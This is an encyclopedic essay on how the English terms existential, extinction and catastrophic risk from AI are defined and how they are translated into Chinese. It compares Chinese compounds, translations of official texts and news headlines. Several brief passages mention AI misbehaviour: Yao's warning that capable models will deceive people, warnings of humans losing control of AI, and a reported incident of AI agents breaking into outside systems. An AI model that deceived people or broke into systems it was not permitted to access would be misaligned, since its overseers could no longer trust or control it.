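# Existential, catastrophic and extinction risk in languages other than English

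## The English terms and the history of the word “existential”

Existential risk, extinction risk and catastrophic risk are the terms English speakers use most when they warn about the worst that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might do. Researchers, company heads and governments have used them in papers, open letters and declarations, and translators have had to find equivalents in Chinese, Japanese, French and many other languages. The terms differ in how much harm they cover and in whether anyone could recover from it. The word “existential” also has a meaning in philosophy and psychology, where it concerns how a person faces freedom, death and the question of what life is for. A translation can therefore be correct by the dictionary and still give readers a milder or harsher warning than the English, or a warning about something else.

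Comparing the wordings is much easier than finding out whether the differences changed how people reacted, because readers in different countries also differ in their politics, their newspapers and what they already think of AI. There is little evidence on whether they did.

### What the three terms mean

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave “existential risk” its technical meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted dangers by their scope (how many people they threaten) and their intensity (how badly each of those people would fare). Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal, which makes six categories. A stolen car is a personal, endurable danger, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential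 risks are both global and terminal. They are risks of an outcome that would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Bostrom adds probability as a third dimension.

Bostrom used “terminal” in a wider sense than “deadly”. He counts a lifetime prison sentence as terminal for the prisoner, since it does irreversible damage to the chance of living the life that person wanted. The same can happen to a whole species. For example, a single government might take control of the world, make revolt impossible through surveillance, and never fall. Bostrom lists regimes of this sort among his scenarios. Billions of people might live under it, raise children and die of old age, but the outcome would still be existential because no later generation could undo it. A Nazi-style Reich that collapsed after ten years would not be existential.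 Bostrom calls it extremely horrible but classes it as “endurable” because humanity could eventually recover.

Bostrom's scenarios fall into four groups, and only one, “bangs”, consists of sudden extinction. In a “crunch”, human life goes on but can never develop much further. In a “shriek”, an advanced civilisation arises, but a narrow and undesirable one. In a “whimper”, an advanced civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses the things people value. He thought crunches much less probable than bangs but gave shrieks a substantial probability, so outcomes with survivors are an important part of his idea.

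Extinction risk, the narrower term, is the risk that no humans are left alive. For present purposes it is one kind of existential risk, although Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of “Earth-originating intelligent life” rather than the present human species. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024) points out that he thinks permanently preventing any transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. On his view, *Homo sapiens* could in principle disappear by turning into something else without anything terrible having happened. But people who warn that AI may cause human extinction mean that everyone dies, and in that sense extinction risk is a kind of existential risk.

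Catastrophic risk has no agreed threshold. Cremer and Kemp, who study and criticise the field of existential risk, report that researchers usually tie "global catastrophic risk" to a great loss of life, for instance a tenth of humanity, and that most proposed definitions include the Black Death. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the people now alive would kill about 800 million. It would be catastrophic but not existential in Bostrom's sense, because the other nine-tenths would still have their farms, laws and libraries and could rebuild, unless the pandemic set off something worse. The influenza of 1918, which killed an estimated 3 to 6 per cent of the world's population, falls below the one-tenth threshold.

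| Outcome | Extinction? | Existential? | Catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every human dies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A world tyranny that never ends | No | Yes | Yes, unless the threshold counts only deaths |
| A world tyranny that falls after ten years | No | No | Depends on the threshold |
| A pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity | No | No | Yes |

The second row shows a weakness in the common view among researchers that every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk, only a worse one. That view holds if “catastrophic” means very large harm of any sort. But if it means many deaths, a permanent tyranny that killed nobody would be existential without being catastrophic. Cremer and Kemp also question whether catastrophic risks can be clearly separated from existential ones. They argue that nobody knows whether one global catastrophe could change the whole course of human history,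 so nobody can say with confidence which disasters humanity would recover from.

Cremer and Kemp also criticise the definition of existential risk for leaving unclear how much potential humanity must lose, how probable it must be that the loss is permanent, and what the potential is for. They argue that under Bostrom's account, a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress is an existential catastrophe, in the same category as a near-term nuclear war that kills everyone. Many people would find that odd. Later writers left out the reference to technology. In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord speaks of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and leaves later generations to settle what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to a potential without first having some idea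 of what it is.

English speakers confuse the terms even when no translation is involved. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in six, and Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction. His figure also covers collapse without recovery and permanent dystopia, so his estimate for extinction alone cannot be higher than one in six.

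### How “existential” got its meanings

English had the adjective “existential” long before anyone spoke of existentialism. Merriam-Webster's entry for *existential* dates the word's first use to 1656. The earliest example in the *Oxford English Dictionary*, according to Grammarphobia's *An existential question* (2015), is from 1693, in the posthumous papers of Thomas Barlow, a bishop of Lincoln. As a student at Oxford in the 1630s, Barlow had written an exercise on whether it is better not to exist than to be miserable. He argued that annihilation would deprive a person of “that existential good”, the good of existing at all. He was writing about the literal end of existence, though of one person and not of a species. Because he wrote in Latin, the English word “existential” in this example is his translator's.

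The poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge gave “existential” a use in logic in 1819, applying it to statements that something exists. Logicians still call the symbol for “there is at least one” the “existential quantifier”, and Dictionary.com's entry for *existential* lists the logical sense separately from the philosophical one.

The philosophical sense of "existential" developed in German and Danish. Historians of philosophy credit Friedrich Schelling, a German philosopher of the early nineteenth century, with first using "existence" in its modern sense, meaning the position of a living subject as opposed to an abstract concept. In Denmark, Søren Kierkegaard built a philosophy on that contrast. According to Kevin Aho's *Existentialism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kierkegaard objected that Hegel's system, which was supposed to comprehend all of reality from the standpoint of eternity,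 makes the individual person accidental. People need some idea of what to do with their lives, he argued, and such a system offers only knowledge. The truths that meet this need have no proof, and living by them brings anxiety. The subtitle of Kierkegaard's *Concluding Unscientific Postscript* (1846) contains the Danish word *existentiel*, and Merriam-Webster's editors trace part of the modern English usage to translations of that word and of the German *existentiell*.

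Martin Heidegger took up the theme in *Being and Time* (1927). He used the everyday German word *Dasein*, “existence”, for the kind of being that humans have. In his account, a person is more like an activity than an object with properties. A person is already busy with tools, other people and plans, cares about things, and faces their own death, which can come at any moment. Jean-Paul Sartre concluded that human beings are free because they have no ready-made nature. In his phrase, their existence precedes their essence, so they have to make themselves into something by choosing, and then answer for their choices.

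The movement got its name late, and Sartre at first rejected the name. The German word *Existentialismus* was in use by 1919, according to the *Oxford English Dictionary*, while Aho credits the French philosopher Gabriel Marcel with introducing “existentialism” in 1943. Both dates can be right if Marcel introduced the word as the French label for Sartre and his circle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Existentialism*, Aho retells Simone de Beauvoir's account, in which Sartre protested that he did not even know what existentialism was. Critics kept using the word, and he and Beauvoir eventually adopted it.

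By the middle of the twentieth century, “existential” had a sense that concerned the meaning of an individual life. “Existential crisis” uses this sense to describe a person's doubt about the purpose of living. The phrase later spread to institutions. *Can a word have an existential crisis?* (by a linguist, Oxford University Press, 2024) collects *New York Times* headlines that attributed existential crises to Iowa, baseball, law schools and *Monday Night Football*. These headlines were about identity rather than survival.

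“Existential threat” returned to the word's basic meaning and refers to a danger to something's existence. Dictionary.com chose “existential” as its word of the year for 2019. Its *From existential threats to existential choices* (2019) illustrates the survival sense with the threat to elephants from poaching and habitat loss, and the philosophical sense with Forky, a plastic spork in *Toy Story 4* who cannot work out what he is for. Politicians drove much of the interest. Searches for the word rose by over 1,000 per cent in June 2019 when Joe Biden called Donald Trump “literally an existential threat to America”, and by 179 per cent in February when Bernie Sanders called climate change an “existential crisis”. Sanders meant survival, or something close to it, so the two phrases do not match the two senses neatly.

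A third use has little to do with either. Grammarphobia observed in 2015 that many people were using the word just to sound urgent, and cited an “existential struggle” in parenting. Merriam-Webster's automatically collected examples from April 2026 include all these uses: Iran regards a war as existential, the loss of desalination plants threatens Kuwait City, and tax day brings on “a mild existential crisis”. In an example from *Fortune*, AI causes the new head of a 102-year-old company an existential crisis, but the example does not concern the survival of humanity.

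A reader of English may take "existential" to refer to survival, to the meaning of life, or just to great importance. Even a reader who thinks of survival may have in mind a country, a regime or a company. Hardly any everyday use of the word would lead a reader to expect the second half of Bostrom's definition, in which humanity survives but permanently loses most of its potential.

### The argument of *Calamity Theory*

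The literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods (2021) report in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, that they have found no interview or essay by anyone in the field that discusses what “existential” means. They write that researchers use the word simply as a synonym for human existence as a whole in crisis, and never consider what Kierkegaard, Heidegger, Beauvoir and others had made of it.

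Schuster and Woods object to more than the vocabulary. In the existential tradition, as they present it, people care about anything at all because they are fragile and mortal, and because nothing guarantees that their lives have meaning. Bostrom also starts from mortality, and his writing is full of anxiety about death, but he treats death and other human limits as problems for technology to overcome, and counts failure to overcome them as a disaster. If technology did overcome them, people would be safe from existential risk because they would no longer be existential beings in the philosophers' sense. Schuster and Woods therefore write that “For Bostrom, the greatest existential risk is to remain existential”. They also argue that existential philosophy starts from particular people in particular bodies, some of whom live with far more danger than others, so discussion of risk should begin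 with colonialism, racism or poverty rather than with the species in general.

There is also evidence that existentialism and the subject of existential risk were once closer together. Kierkegaard opens *Fear and Trembling* (1843) with human generations replacing one another like leaves in a forest, and asks how empty life would be if only oblivion awaited them. Thirty years later, Nietzsche began an essay with a fable about clever animals on a remote star who invent knowledge and then die when the star cools. In 1979, more than twenty years before Bostrom, the existentialist Hans Jonas, a former student of Heidegger's, wrote a book on roughly Bostrom's subject, covering nuclear war, environmental destruction and genetic engineering. He argued that human beings have a duty to ensure that humanity exists in the future and is fit to bear responsibility, but no duty to make it perfect or immortal.

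The objection that a definition must respect a word's earlier meanings counts very little against the technical term. Bostrom stated what he meant by an existential risk, and a reader can apply his definition without having heard of Heidegger. Other fields routinely give words technical senses. The linguist at Oxford University Press recalls that colleagues in the sciences dislike hearing “theory” used for a hunch, and that linguists gave “deep structure” a technical sense which outsiders then took for hidden meaning. Nobody objects that the logicians' term “existential quantifier” doesn't follow Kierkegaard's usage. The claim that risk researchers took the word from the existentialists is also shaky, because it assumes that the word belonged to the existentialists. English speakers had used it of plain existence, and Barlow even of annihilation, for about two centuries before Kierkegaard's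 *Postscript*. A reviewer of *Calamity Theory* in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective calls the overlap a “coincidence of word choice”, but still finds it fruitful to examine Bostrom's work from the existentialist tradition.

The idea is older than the term. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace the thought of human extinction by natural causes to the nineteenth century, to Byron's poem “Darkness” and Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826). They argue that it could hardly have arisen much earlier, because scientists largely denied that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to vanished animals. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might “put an end to the human race”. In 1983 the philosopher John Somerville founded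 a society against nuclear “omnicide”, the killing of everyone. Bostrom's term later gave a single name to both extinction and ruin that humanity survives but never repairs.

The stronger argument in *Calamity Theory* does not depend on the history of the word “existential”. Schuster and Woods object that the concept of “potential” assumes one contested picture of a good future, in which humans give way to something more intelligent. This objection would stand even if Bostrom had called his subject “terminal global risk”, and Cremer and Kemp make nearly the same one without mentioning Sartre.

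The other meanings of “existential” do matter, though only to readers who have never seen the definition. Bostrom's definition settles the word's meaning within a journal article, but a headline, a petition or a minister's speech doesn't include it, so readers fall back on whatever the word already means to them. That depends on present usage, and the word's history helps only to explain why that usage is split. The split can differ in another language. Japanese, for instance, has a philosophers' word for existence, *jitsuzon*, beside the ordinary one, so a translator has to choose between them where an English writer can leave the meaning open.

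### The same ambiguity in English

The word “existential” is ambiguous even within English. In July 2023, some weeks after prominent AI researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits of the University of Massachusetts Boston responded with an essay, *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb*, first published by The Conversation. Eisikovits (2023) rejects the claim that AI threatens a catastrophe but argues that it does pose an existential danger “in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense”.

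He gives three examples. Making judgements, such as whom to hire or who should get a loan, is part of being human, and people lose practice and get worse at it as they hand these decisions to algorithms. People value what they find by accident, and recommendation systems replace accident with prediction. Students learn to think by writing, and chatbots are making writing assignments useless to teachers. He concludes that the species will survive all this, but that its way of existing will be poorer. He argued against the apocalyptic sense partly on the grounds that existing AI could only carry out specific tasks and was far from making and pursuing its own plans. That described the systems of 2023 and no longer fits later ones, but his distinction between the two senses does not depend on it.

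*Scientific American* reprinted the essay as *AI Is an Existential Threat*, with a headline that goes on to say that the threat is not the one readers think. That works only if readers first take “existential threat” to mean a threat to survival and can then grasp the other meaning within a line. *Fortune*'s headline for the same essay has AI making you “question your humanity”. That is the wrong sense of “existential”, closer to an existential crisis than to anything Eisikovits argues. He is worried that people will lose abilities, whether or not they ever ask themselves a question about it.

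This is good evidence that educated readers of English can take the word either way, but one philosopher and two headline writers are too few to show how many do. The two senses are also not always as far apart as Eisikovits makes them. If the loss of judgement he describes became total and permanent everywhere, human beings could never again govern their own affairs. Human life would continue but its potential would be gone, which is very close to what Bostrom means by a crunch. Eisikovits claims nothing so drastic, but an extreme case of the philosophical sense would meet the part of the technical definition that the public hardly knows, the permanent loss of human potential without extinction.

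### Comparing a warning in two languages

Four questions bring out what a translated warning keeps and what it changes.

1. Who is harmed: some people, a country, most of humanity, or everyone?
2. How final is the harm? Can the survivors recover, and are there any survivors?
3. How likely does the sentence make it sound?
4. Which sense does an ordinary reader hear first, that is, a reader who has studied neither Bostrom nor Sartre?

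The first three questions adapt Bostrom's scope, intensity and probability. Bostrom used "probability" to mean the best estimate anyone can make of how likely the outcome is, but a translator deals only with how probable a sentence makes the outcome seem. Linguists call this modal strength, and it lies mostly in small words such as "may", "could" and "will". Severity depends on how bad the harm is, how many people it reaches and how final it is. The fourth question has no counterpart in Bostrom because he could rely on his own definition.

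The sentences “Advanced AI may pose an existential risk,” “Advanced AI could cause human extinction” and “Advanced AI will cause catastrophic harm” differ in scope, severity and certainty. The second is the plainest. It describes a final outcome that harms everyone, and “could” leaves the likelihood open. The first covers more outcomes, including permanent tyranny, but many readers will find it weaker because “existential” is abstract and they may also hear its philosophical sense. It also doesn't state whose existence is at risk, and it expresses uncertainty twice, with “may” and “risk.” The third describes a less severe outcome than the other two but is far more certain. Translating the first sentence as the second would make the warning clearer but narrower, and changing “will” to “may” in the third would weaken it even if the nouns stayed the same. There may therefore be no single answer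 to whether a translation is “stronger” than its original.

Translators often copy a new foreign term piece by piece, producing a calque. The French for “skyscraper”, for example, is *gratte-ciel*, from *gratte* (“scrapes”) and *ciel* (“sky”). A calque of “existential risk” joins the target language's adjective for “existential” to its noun for “risk”. Specialists like calques because anyone who knows the English term will recognise them. But the adjective already has its own associations in the target language. If people know it mainly from philosophy lessons, they will think of the philosophical sense first, however carefully an expert has defined the calque. The alternative is to translate the meaning, with a phrase such as “threat to humanity's survival”. Any reader will understand this at once, but it leaves out the outcomes in Bostrom's definition that humanity survives.

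The usual check is back-translation. A second translator, who ideally has not seen the original, translates the text back into the original language so that the two versions can be compared line by line. If “existential risk” returns as “danger to survival”, or “could” as “will”, the meaning has changed, though either translator may have caused the change. Back-translation is good at catching changes in who is harmed, how final the harm is and how likely it sounds. It is nearly useless for the fourth question, how readers understand the term. A calque of “existential risk” will come back as “existential risk” even if most readers took it for a remark about the meaning of life, and the only way to find out is to ask them.

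## Chinese words for existential, extinction and catastrophic risk

Chinese has two common words for “existence”. 生存 (*shengcun*) means staying alive, and 存在 (*cunzai*) means being there at all. John Gittings, who studies how far China has an idea of existential risk, reports in *Existential Risk* (2025) that “existential risk” is usually translated as 生存风险, “survival risk”.

The usual rendering uses 生存 ("survival"), which removes the existentialist sense of "existential". But hardly any readers will think of the permanent tyranny that Bostrom counts as an existential risk, because the people living under it stay alive.

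### What the characters mean

In 生存, 生 means to live or be born, and 存 means to last, keep or remain. Together they form the ordinary word for surviving or getting by, and 生存压力 (“survival pressure”) is the strain of earning a living. In 风险 (*fengxian*), 风 means wind and 险 means danger, and together they form the standard word for risk in finance, medicine and other fields. 生存风险 is therefore easy to understand, but it does not specify whose survival is at risk. A manager can use it for the risk that a company will fail. If a text about AI neither defines the term nor adds 人类 (“humankind”), readers might think first of jobs and firms.

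生存 is a natural word for everyone's survival when the writer specifies whose survival is meant. *我们的共同议程*, the Chinese version of the UN Secretary-General's report *Our Common Agenda*, describes the disastrous consequences of climate change as threatening 我们自身的生存, “our own survival”. The wording is formal and official, and it does not sound borrowed from another language.

生存性风险 adds the suffix 性 (*xing*, “nature” or “quality”), which works much like “-al” in English. The term means “risk of the survival kind”. Its meaning is nearly the same as that of the shorter 生存风险, but it looks like a technical term, so a careful reader may expect a definition.

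存在风险 translates the other sense of "existential". 在 means to be present, and 存在 is the word philosophers use for existence or being. But 存在 is also an everyday verb meaning "to exist" or "there is", and 存在风险 is already a common phrase meaning "there are risks". As a translation of "AI existential risk", 人工智能存在风险 therefore reads as a complete sentence, "AI carries risks". Adding the suffix 性, as in 存在性风险, removes the ambiguity because 存在性 can only be a noun or an adjective. Mathematicians use 存在性 for the existence of a solution.

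存在主义 (*cunzai zhuyi*), from 存在 plus 主义 (“-ism”), is the philosophy of existentialism. “Existential crisis” can reasonably be translated as 存在主义危机, since it concerns the meaning of a life. Translating “existential risk” as 存在主义风险 would be a mistake, because the Chinese means something like “existentialism risk” and would lead readers to connect the danger with the philosophy. The mistake is easy to make because English–Chinese dictionaries give “existentialist” as one meaning of “existential”.

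灭绝 (*miejue*) is much blunter. 灭 means to put out a fire or to wipe out, and 绝 means to cut off or come to an end. 灭绝 is the normal word for the extinction of animals and plants. The World Economic Forum's English text has the phrase "being pushed towards extinction" for thousands of species, and the Chinese text has 濒临灭绝, "on the brink of extinction". 灭绝 can also take an object, and then it means to exterminate. Genocide is 种族灭绝, "exterminating a race". The English noun "extinction" describes an outcome without specifying its cause, whereas 灭绝 can also describe an act of killing. It is at least as severe as "extinction", and in some sentences it is harsher.

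灾难性 (*zainanxing*) means “catastrophic”. It combines 灾, “disaster”, and 难, “calamity”, with the suffix 性. Like the English word, it has no set threshold, and people use it just as loosely. For example, Chinese engineers use 灾难性遗忘, “catastrophic forgetting”, when a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one.

巨灾 (*juzai*), literally “huge disaster”, is the insurance industry's word for a catastrophe, as in catastrophe insurance (巨灾保险) and catastrophe bonds (巨灾债券). Typical examples are earthquakes, floods and typhoons, which the industry expects to recur somewhere and whose risk it can price and share. The literal meaning seems to suit a risk of very large harm, but applied to AI, the word would suggest damage that a large enough fund could cover.

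The table compares the compounds. Its last column is based on everyday usage, since improving on that would require a survey of readers.

| Chinese | Pinyin | Literal meaning | What an ordinary reader is likely to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 生存风险 | *shengcun fengxian* | survival risk | A danger to the survival of a species, a firm or a household |
| 生存性风险 | *shengcunxing fengxian* | survival-type risk | The same, in more technical dress |
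| 存在风险 | *cunzai fengxian* | existence risk | “There are risks” |
| 存在性风险 | *cunzaixing fengxian* | existence-type risk | A specialist's term, perhaps a philosopher's |
| 存在主义风险 | *cunzai zhuyi fengxian* | existentialism risk | Something to do with existentialist philosophy |
| 人类灭绝风险 | *renlei miejue fengxian* | human extinction risk | Everyone dies |
| 灾难性风险 | *zainanxing fengxian* | disaster-type risk | Very large harm of any sort |
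| 巨灾风险 | *juzai fengxian* | huge-disaster risk | An earthquake or flood, as an insurer sees it |

None of the compounds naturally covers the whole of Bostrom's definition. 生存风险 comes close to 灭绝风险 in meaning, since the opposite of surviving is dying, but it sounds much less emotional. Chinese has stronger ways to say that survival is at stake, such as 生死存亡, "life or death, survival or ruin", which speakers use of nations and armies at their worst moments. 生存风险 is flat by comparison, but it is a fair translation because "existential risk" is flat in English too.

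### How often Chinese writers use the term

Gittings found that 生存风险 appears mostly in translations or summaries of foreign research, of which there have been few. He mentions two exceptions to the general lack of coverage. Chinese media regularly cover the Doomsday Clock, the annual estimate by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* of how near the world is to disaster. In April 2022, the *Economic Observer*, a Chinese business newspaper, ran a long review of Toby Ord's *The Precipice*.

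The Chinese edition of Ord's book is titled 危崖, “perilous cliff”. Its subtitle, “Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity”, uses the longer form, 生存性风险, for “existential risk”. Anyone who sees only the cover, or a headline about the review, will learn that the book is about survival. Ord's one-in-six estimate is therefore at least as easy to mistake for the chance of extinction in Chinese as in English. Gittings (2024), in the English research note *China's Perception of Existential Risk*, gives it as the chance of “global catastrophe”, which is too broad.

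Gittings then turned from translations to texts by Chinese institutions, looking for the idea under any name. He read the government's long policy statements from 2019 onwards and the official commentary on them. He also surveyed the 2024 contents of six leading Chinese foreign affairs journals for articles on the kind of global crisis described in a 2023 government white paper. He found only a few, and their coverage was limited. The closest to a themed treatment was a special issue of *World Economics and Politics*, from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, on a turbulent world and national security. Most of it concerned the study of national security that a great power needs to protect itself. One essay at the end briefly discussed global threats, including climate change, terrorism, cross-border crime, pandemics and refugees.

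The survey has some value because Chinese scholars would be expected to discuss dangers to the whole world in these journals. But Gittings was looking for a subject, not counting a word, and he gives no totals, so he cannot show how often 生存风险 appeared. One year of foreign affairs journals also leaves out computer science, philosophy and public health. When he began the project, he deliberately excluded AI, which he did not regard as a threat on the same level as nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, except where its misuse might set off a nuclear war. By 2025 he noted a rapid rise in Chinese attention to AI safety, so his finding that the term appears mainly in translations may be out of date for AI, the field in which English speakers use it most.

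His working definition of “existential risk” is also broader than Bostrom's and includes the collapse or serious impairment of civilisation, whether or not people could rebuild. A broad definition should make the idea easier to find, so it is more striking that he found so little. In the 2024 note he adds that he had not yet identified a research body in China that covered the whole field the way centres in Oxford and Cambridge did, although Chinese researchers worked at several of the foreign centres.

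The English phrase also poses a political difficulty. When Gittings searched online for “China” and “existential risk”, the most prominent results were about Western politicians and commentators who called China an “existential threat” to their security. A Chinese official who follows the English-language press may associate “existential” mainly with accusations against China.

### The white paper that became “existential” in English

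On 26 September 2023 China's State Council Information Office published *A Global Community of Shared Future*, a white paper on the country's foreign policy. The preface to the official English version describes a planet facing immense and unprecedented crises, and concludes that whether human civilisation can survive them “has become an existential issue that must be squarely faced”. Gittings thinks it is hard to find a comparable policy statement from any other major power.

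The Chinese text uses the adjective 现实 (*xianshi*), as Gittings points out, and does not contain the word “existential”. 现 means present or to appear, and 实 means solid or true. As a noun, 现实 means “reality”, and as an adjective it means “actual”, “practical” or “realistic”. A 现实问题 is a problem that people have to deal with now, rather than a theoretical one. With his correction, the sentence means roughly that whether human civilisation can survive has become an actual issue that people must face squarely.

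Here the translation ran from Chinese into English, the reverse of the usual direction, and the English wrongly suggests that Chinese officials had adopted the vocabulary of Oxford philosophers. Yet the translators added very little severity. The phrase “whether human civilization can survive”, which Gittings does not question, already gives the scale of the harm, and “existential” only repeats it. The translation did lose the emphasis on timing. The Chinese adjective means that the question is no longer hypothetical, which is arguably the more urgent thing to tell a reader.

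The translators also worked freely in other passages. China Daily's *双语金句来了!收藏转发学习!* (2023), a collection of the paper's best lines in both languages, gives the Chinese title, 携手构建人类命运共同体. 命运 means "fate" or "destiny", so the title calls for building a community of common fate, but the English has the gentler "shared future". A line rejecting 弱肉强食, "the weak are meat for the strong", as a way for humans to live together becomes a remark about "the obsession with superior strength". The translators softened these phrases but chose a grander one in the preface. "Existential", a word that English readers expect near "crisis" and "survive", was probably a similar stylistic choice, which makes it poor evidence of a doctrine.

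After the word appeared in the English text, others used similar language. A China Daily editorial published the same day, *Global community only way to pass tests of times* (2023), called for a guiding beacon for sustainable development, “crucial for our survival as a species”. This implied a greater possible loss, because the species can survive the fall of a civilisation. Two days later, the newspaper's global edition carried *For the common good* by the sociologist Martin Albrow (2023), which listed “four major existential threats”: nuclear warfare, environmental degradation, global warming and runaway AI.

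According to Gittings, the commentary that followed in China rarely discussed the opening about unprecedented crises, and focused instead on multipolarity, opposition to hegemony, Chinese culture and the Belt and Road programme of overseas building projects. An essay from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, named only one specific threat to the world, bullying by hegemonic powers.

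The weaker adjective does not seem to explain this. Commentators also passed over the paper's image of nuclear war as a sword of Damocles hanging over humanity, which no translator had weakened. They were writing about a foreign policy programme and focused on its policies. The white paper's wording clearly differs between the two languages, and so does its reception, but nothing connects the two differences.

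### “Extinction” in Chinese print

At least one Chinese institution has been willing to print that AI might make humanity extinct (灭绝). *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024 by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, warns that unchecked AI could end in “the marginalization or extinction of humanity”. The 25 researchers who wrote it include three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management then published a Chinese translation, set paragraph by paragraph beneath the English, which renders the phrase as 人类被边缘化或灭绝. 边缘 means “edge”, 化 means “-ise” and 被 marks the passive, so the Chinese literally means “humanity is pushed to the edge, or made extinct”.

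The word appears in full on the website of one of China's leading universities, under the name of the country's most celebrated computer scientist. The warning also covers something close to both halves of Bostrom's definition, extinction and the permanent loss of human control, without using a Chinese word for “existential”. The translators rendered the general term in the paper's title, “extreme risks”, as 极端风险. 极端 means “extreme” in the same everyday sense as in English, and has no history in philosophy or insurance that could confuse its meaning.

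The side-by-side layout also lets readers compare how likely the harms sound in each language. The Chinese version of the extinction passage keeps the uncertainty of the English. Bengio and colleagues wrote that people "may" lose control, that harms "could" escalate and that the process "could" end in extinction, and the Chinese uses 可能 ("possibly") each time. This loses only the small difference between "may" and "could".

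Elsewhere the translation is more certain than the original:

- Growing capabilities “may soon massively amplify” AI's impact in English. In Chinese the impact 将会, “will”, grow greatly, and “soon” has gone.
- AI systems “threaten to” amplify social injustice in English, and in Chinese they 会, “will”, aggravate it.
- The “possibility” of rapid, transformative progress becomes progress that is 极有可能, “extremely likely”.

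The policy demands, by contrast, became weaker in Chinese. Bengio and colleagues want governments to be ready to "license" the development of exceptionally capable systems, which the translation changes to "manage" (管理). "Halt" becomes "pause" (暂停). They also want regulators to require whistleblower protection, incident reports and a register of key facts about frontier systems, but the translation keeps only the register. The school introduced the text as a translation of the whole article and gave no reason for the changes. Most of them could be the result of condensing a long policy section as easily as of caution. A reader who checked only the nouns for harm would have missed them.

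Chinese news sites also use 灭绝. In September 2026 two researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned publicly that AI might kill everyone, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the response in Washington under the headline *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026). The phrase AI灭绝人类 uses 灭绝 as a verb with an object: “AI exterminates humanity”. The headline leaves out “may”, although the first sentence of the story says that AI 可能 (“may”) lead to human extinction in the near future. The headline is more certain than the warning, and more violent because it presents extinction as something AI does. English headline writers drop “may” just as readily, but they would have to replace the word “extinction” to describe it as an action in the same way.

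The same story uses 灾难性风险, “catastrophic risk”, when it reports that Senator Ted Cruz had mentioned legislation on the subject. The difference in severity between the researchers' word, “extinction”, and the senator's, “catastrophe”, is as clear in Chinese as it is in English.

Chinese journalists also mix the terms. *AI回答如何毁灭人类，杀手机器人被排在最后* (2026), from the Phoenix news site's technology section (凤凰网科技), reports on a *Business Insider* experiment that asked four chatbots how AI might cause human extinction and which routes were most likely. The body of the article uses 灭绝 (“extinction”) for the question, while the headline uses 毁灭人类 (“destroy humanity”), which is equally dramatic but less exact. Gemini's top answer was that humans lose control of advanced systems, which the article calls the most likely AI 灾难 (“disaster”). Some or all people could survive that outcome, although the question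 was about extinction. This confusion came from the experiment, not from the Chinese language.

The word 存续 has also recently appeared for the same idea. 新浪网's *桑德斯宣布AI为国家紧急状态* (2026), a video caption from December on the portal Sina, describes Senator Bernie Sanders's worry about the effect of advanced AI on 人类未来存续, roughly "whether humanity goes on existing in future". The caption does not use 生存风险. 续 means to continue, so 存续 is "continued existence". It is a little formal, and closer to Bostrom's meaning than 生存 is, because it refers to something carrying on over time. It still doesn't cover a future in which humanity survives in a permanently ruined state.

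### Yao's warning and the Capitol Hill panel

The white paper shows that the Chinese term can't be reliably guessed from the English. "Existential" in an English text may stand for 生存, 生存性, 存在性, 存续 or, as in the white paper, 现实. This uncertainty affects the best-known Chinese statement of the kind. In June 2025 Andrew Yao warned that once large models become intelligent enough they will deceive people, and the *South China Morning Post* reported that he had spoken of "existential risks". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) repeats the phrase. It is a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns for international limits on AI, and collects Chinese statements that suggest a willingness to cooperate.

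The English quotation is the reporter's translation, so it does not show which Chinese term Yao used. He most likely said 生存风险 or its longer form, because that is the standard equivalent and he would know it; he has also signed bilingual statements with Western scientists. In that case his Chinese listeners heard “risks to survival”, which is clearer than “existential risks” and somewhat narrower. If he said 存在性风险, they heard something more abstract. His meaning is fairly clear either way, because the year before he had put his name to an article in *Science* that used the word “extinction”.

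In the quotations that MIRI collected, only two scholars, Yao and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, use "existential", writing in English about addressing "the existential risks of AI". The officials speak of control instead. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control", and in 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations compared uncontrolled AI to a runaway horse. The everyday Chinese for loss of control is 失控, from 失, "to lose", and 控, "to control". IT之家 uses it for AI agents that broke into outside systems, an incident that engineers can clean up, while 凤凰网科技 uses it for a slow slide in which humans become unable to intervene. A reader therefore cannot tell from the word how severe or lasting an event an official has in mind.

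The gap between the label and the speakers' own words is clearest in an event held in English. On 30 April 2026 Sanders chaired a panel on Capitol Hill called “Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence and International Cooperation”. The speakers were Xue Lan, head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG); Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance; Max Tegmark of MIT; and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. I-AIIG's English account, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), reports that all four agreed that uncontrollable AI is a plausible outcome and that current assessments may underestimate the danger. It attributes the phrase “potentially catastrophic risks” to Sanders.

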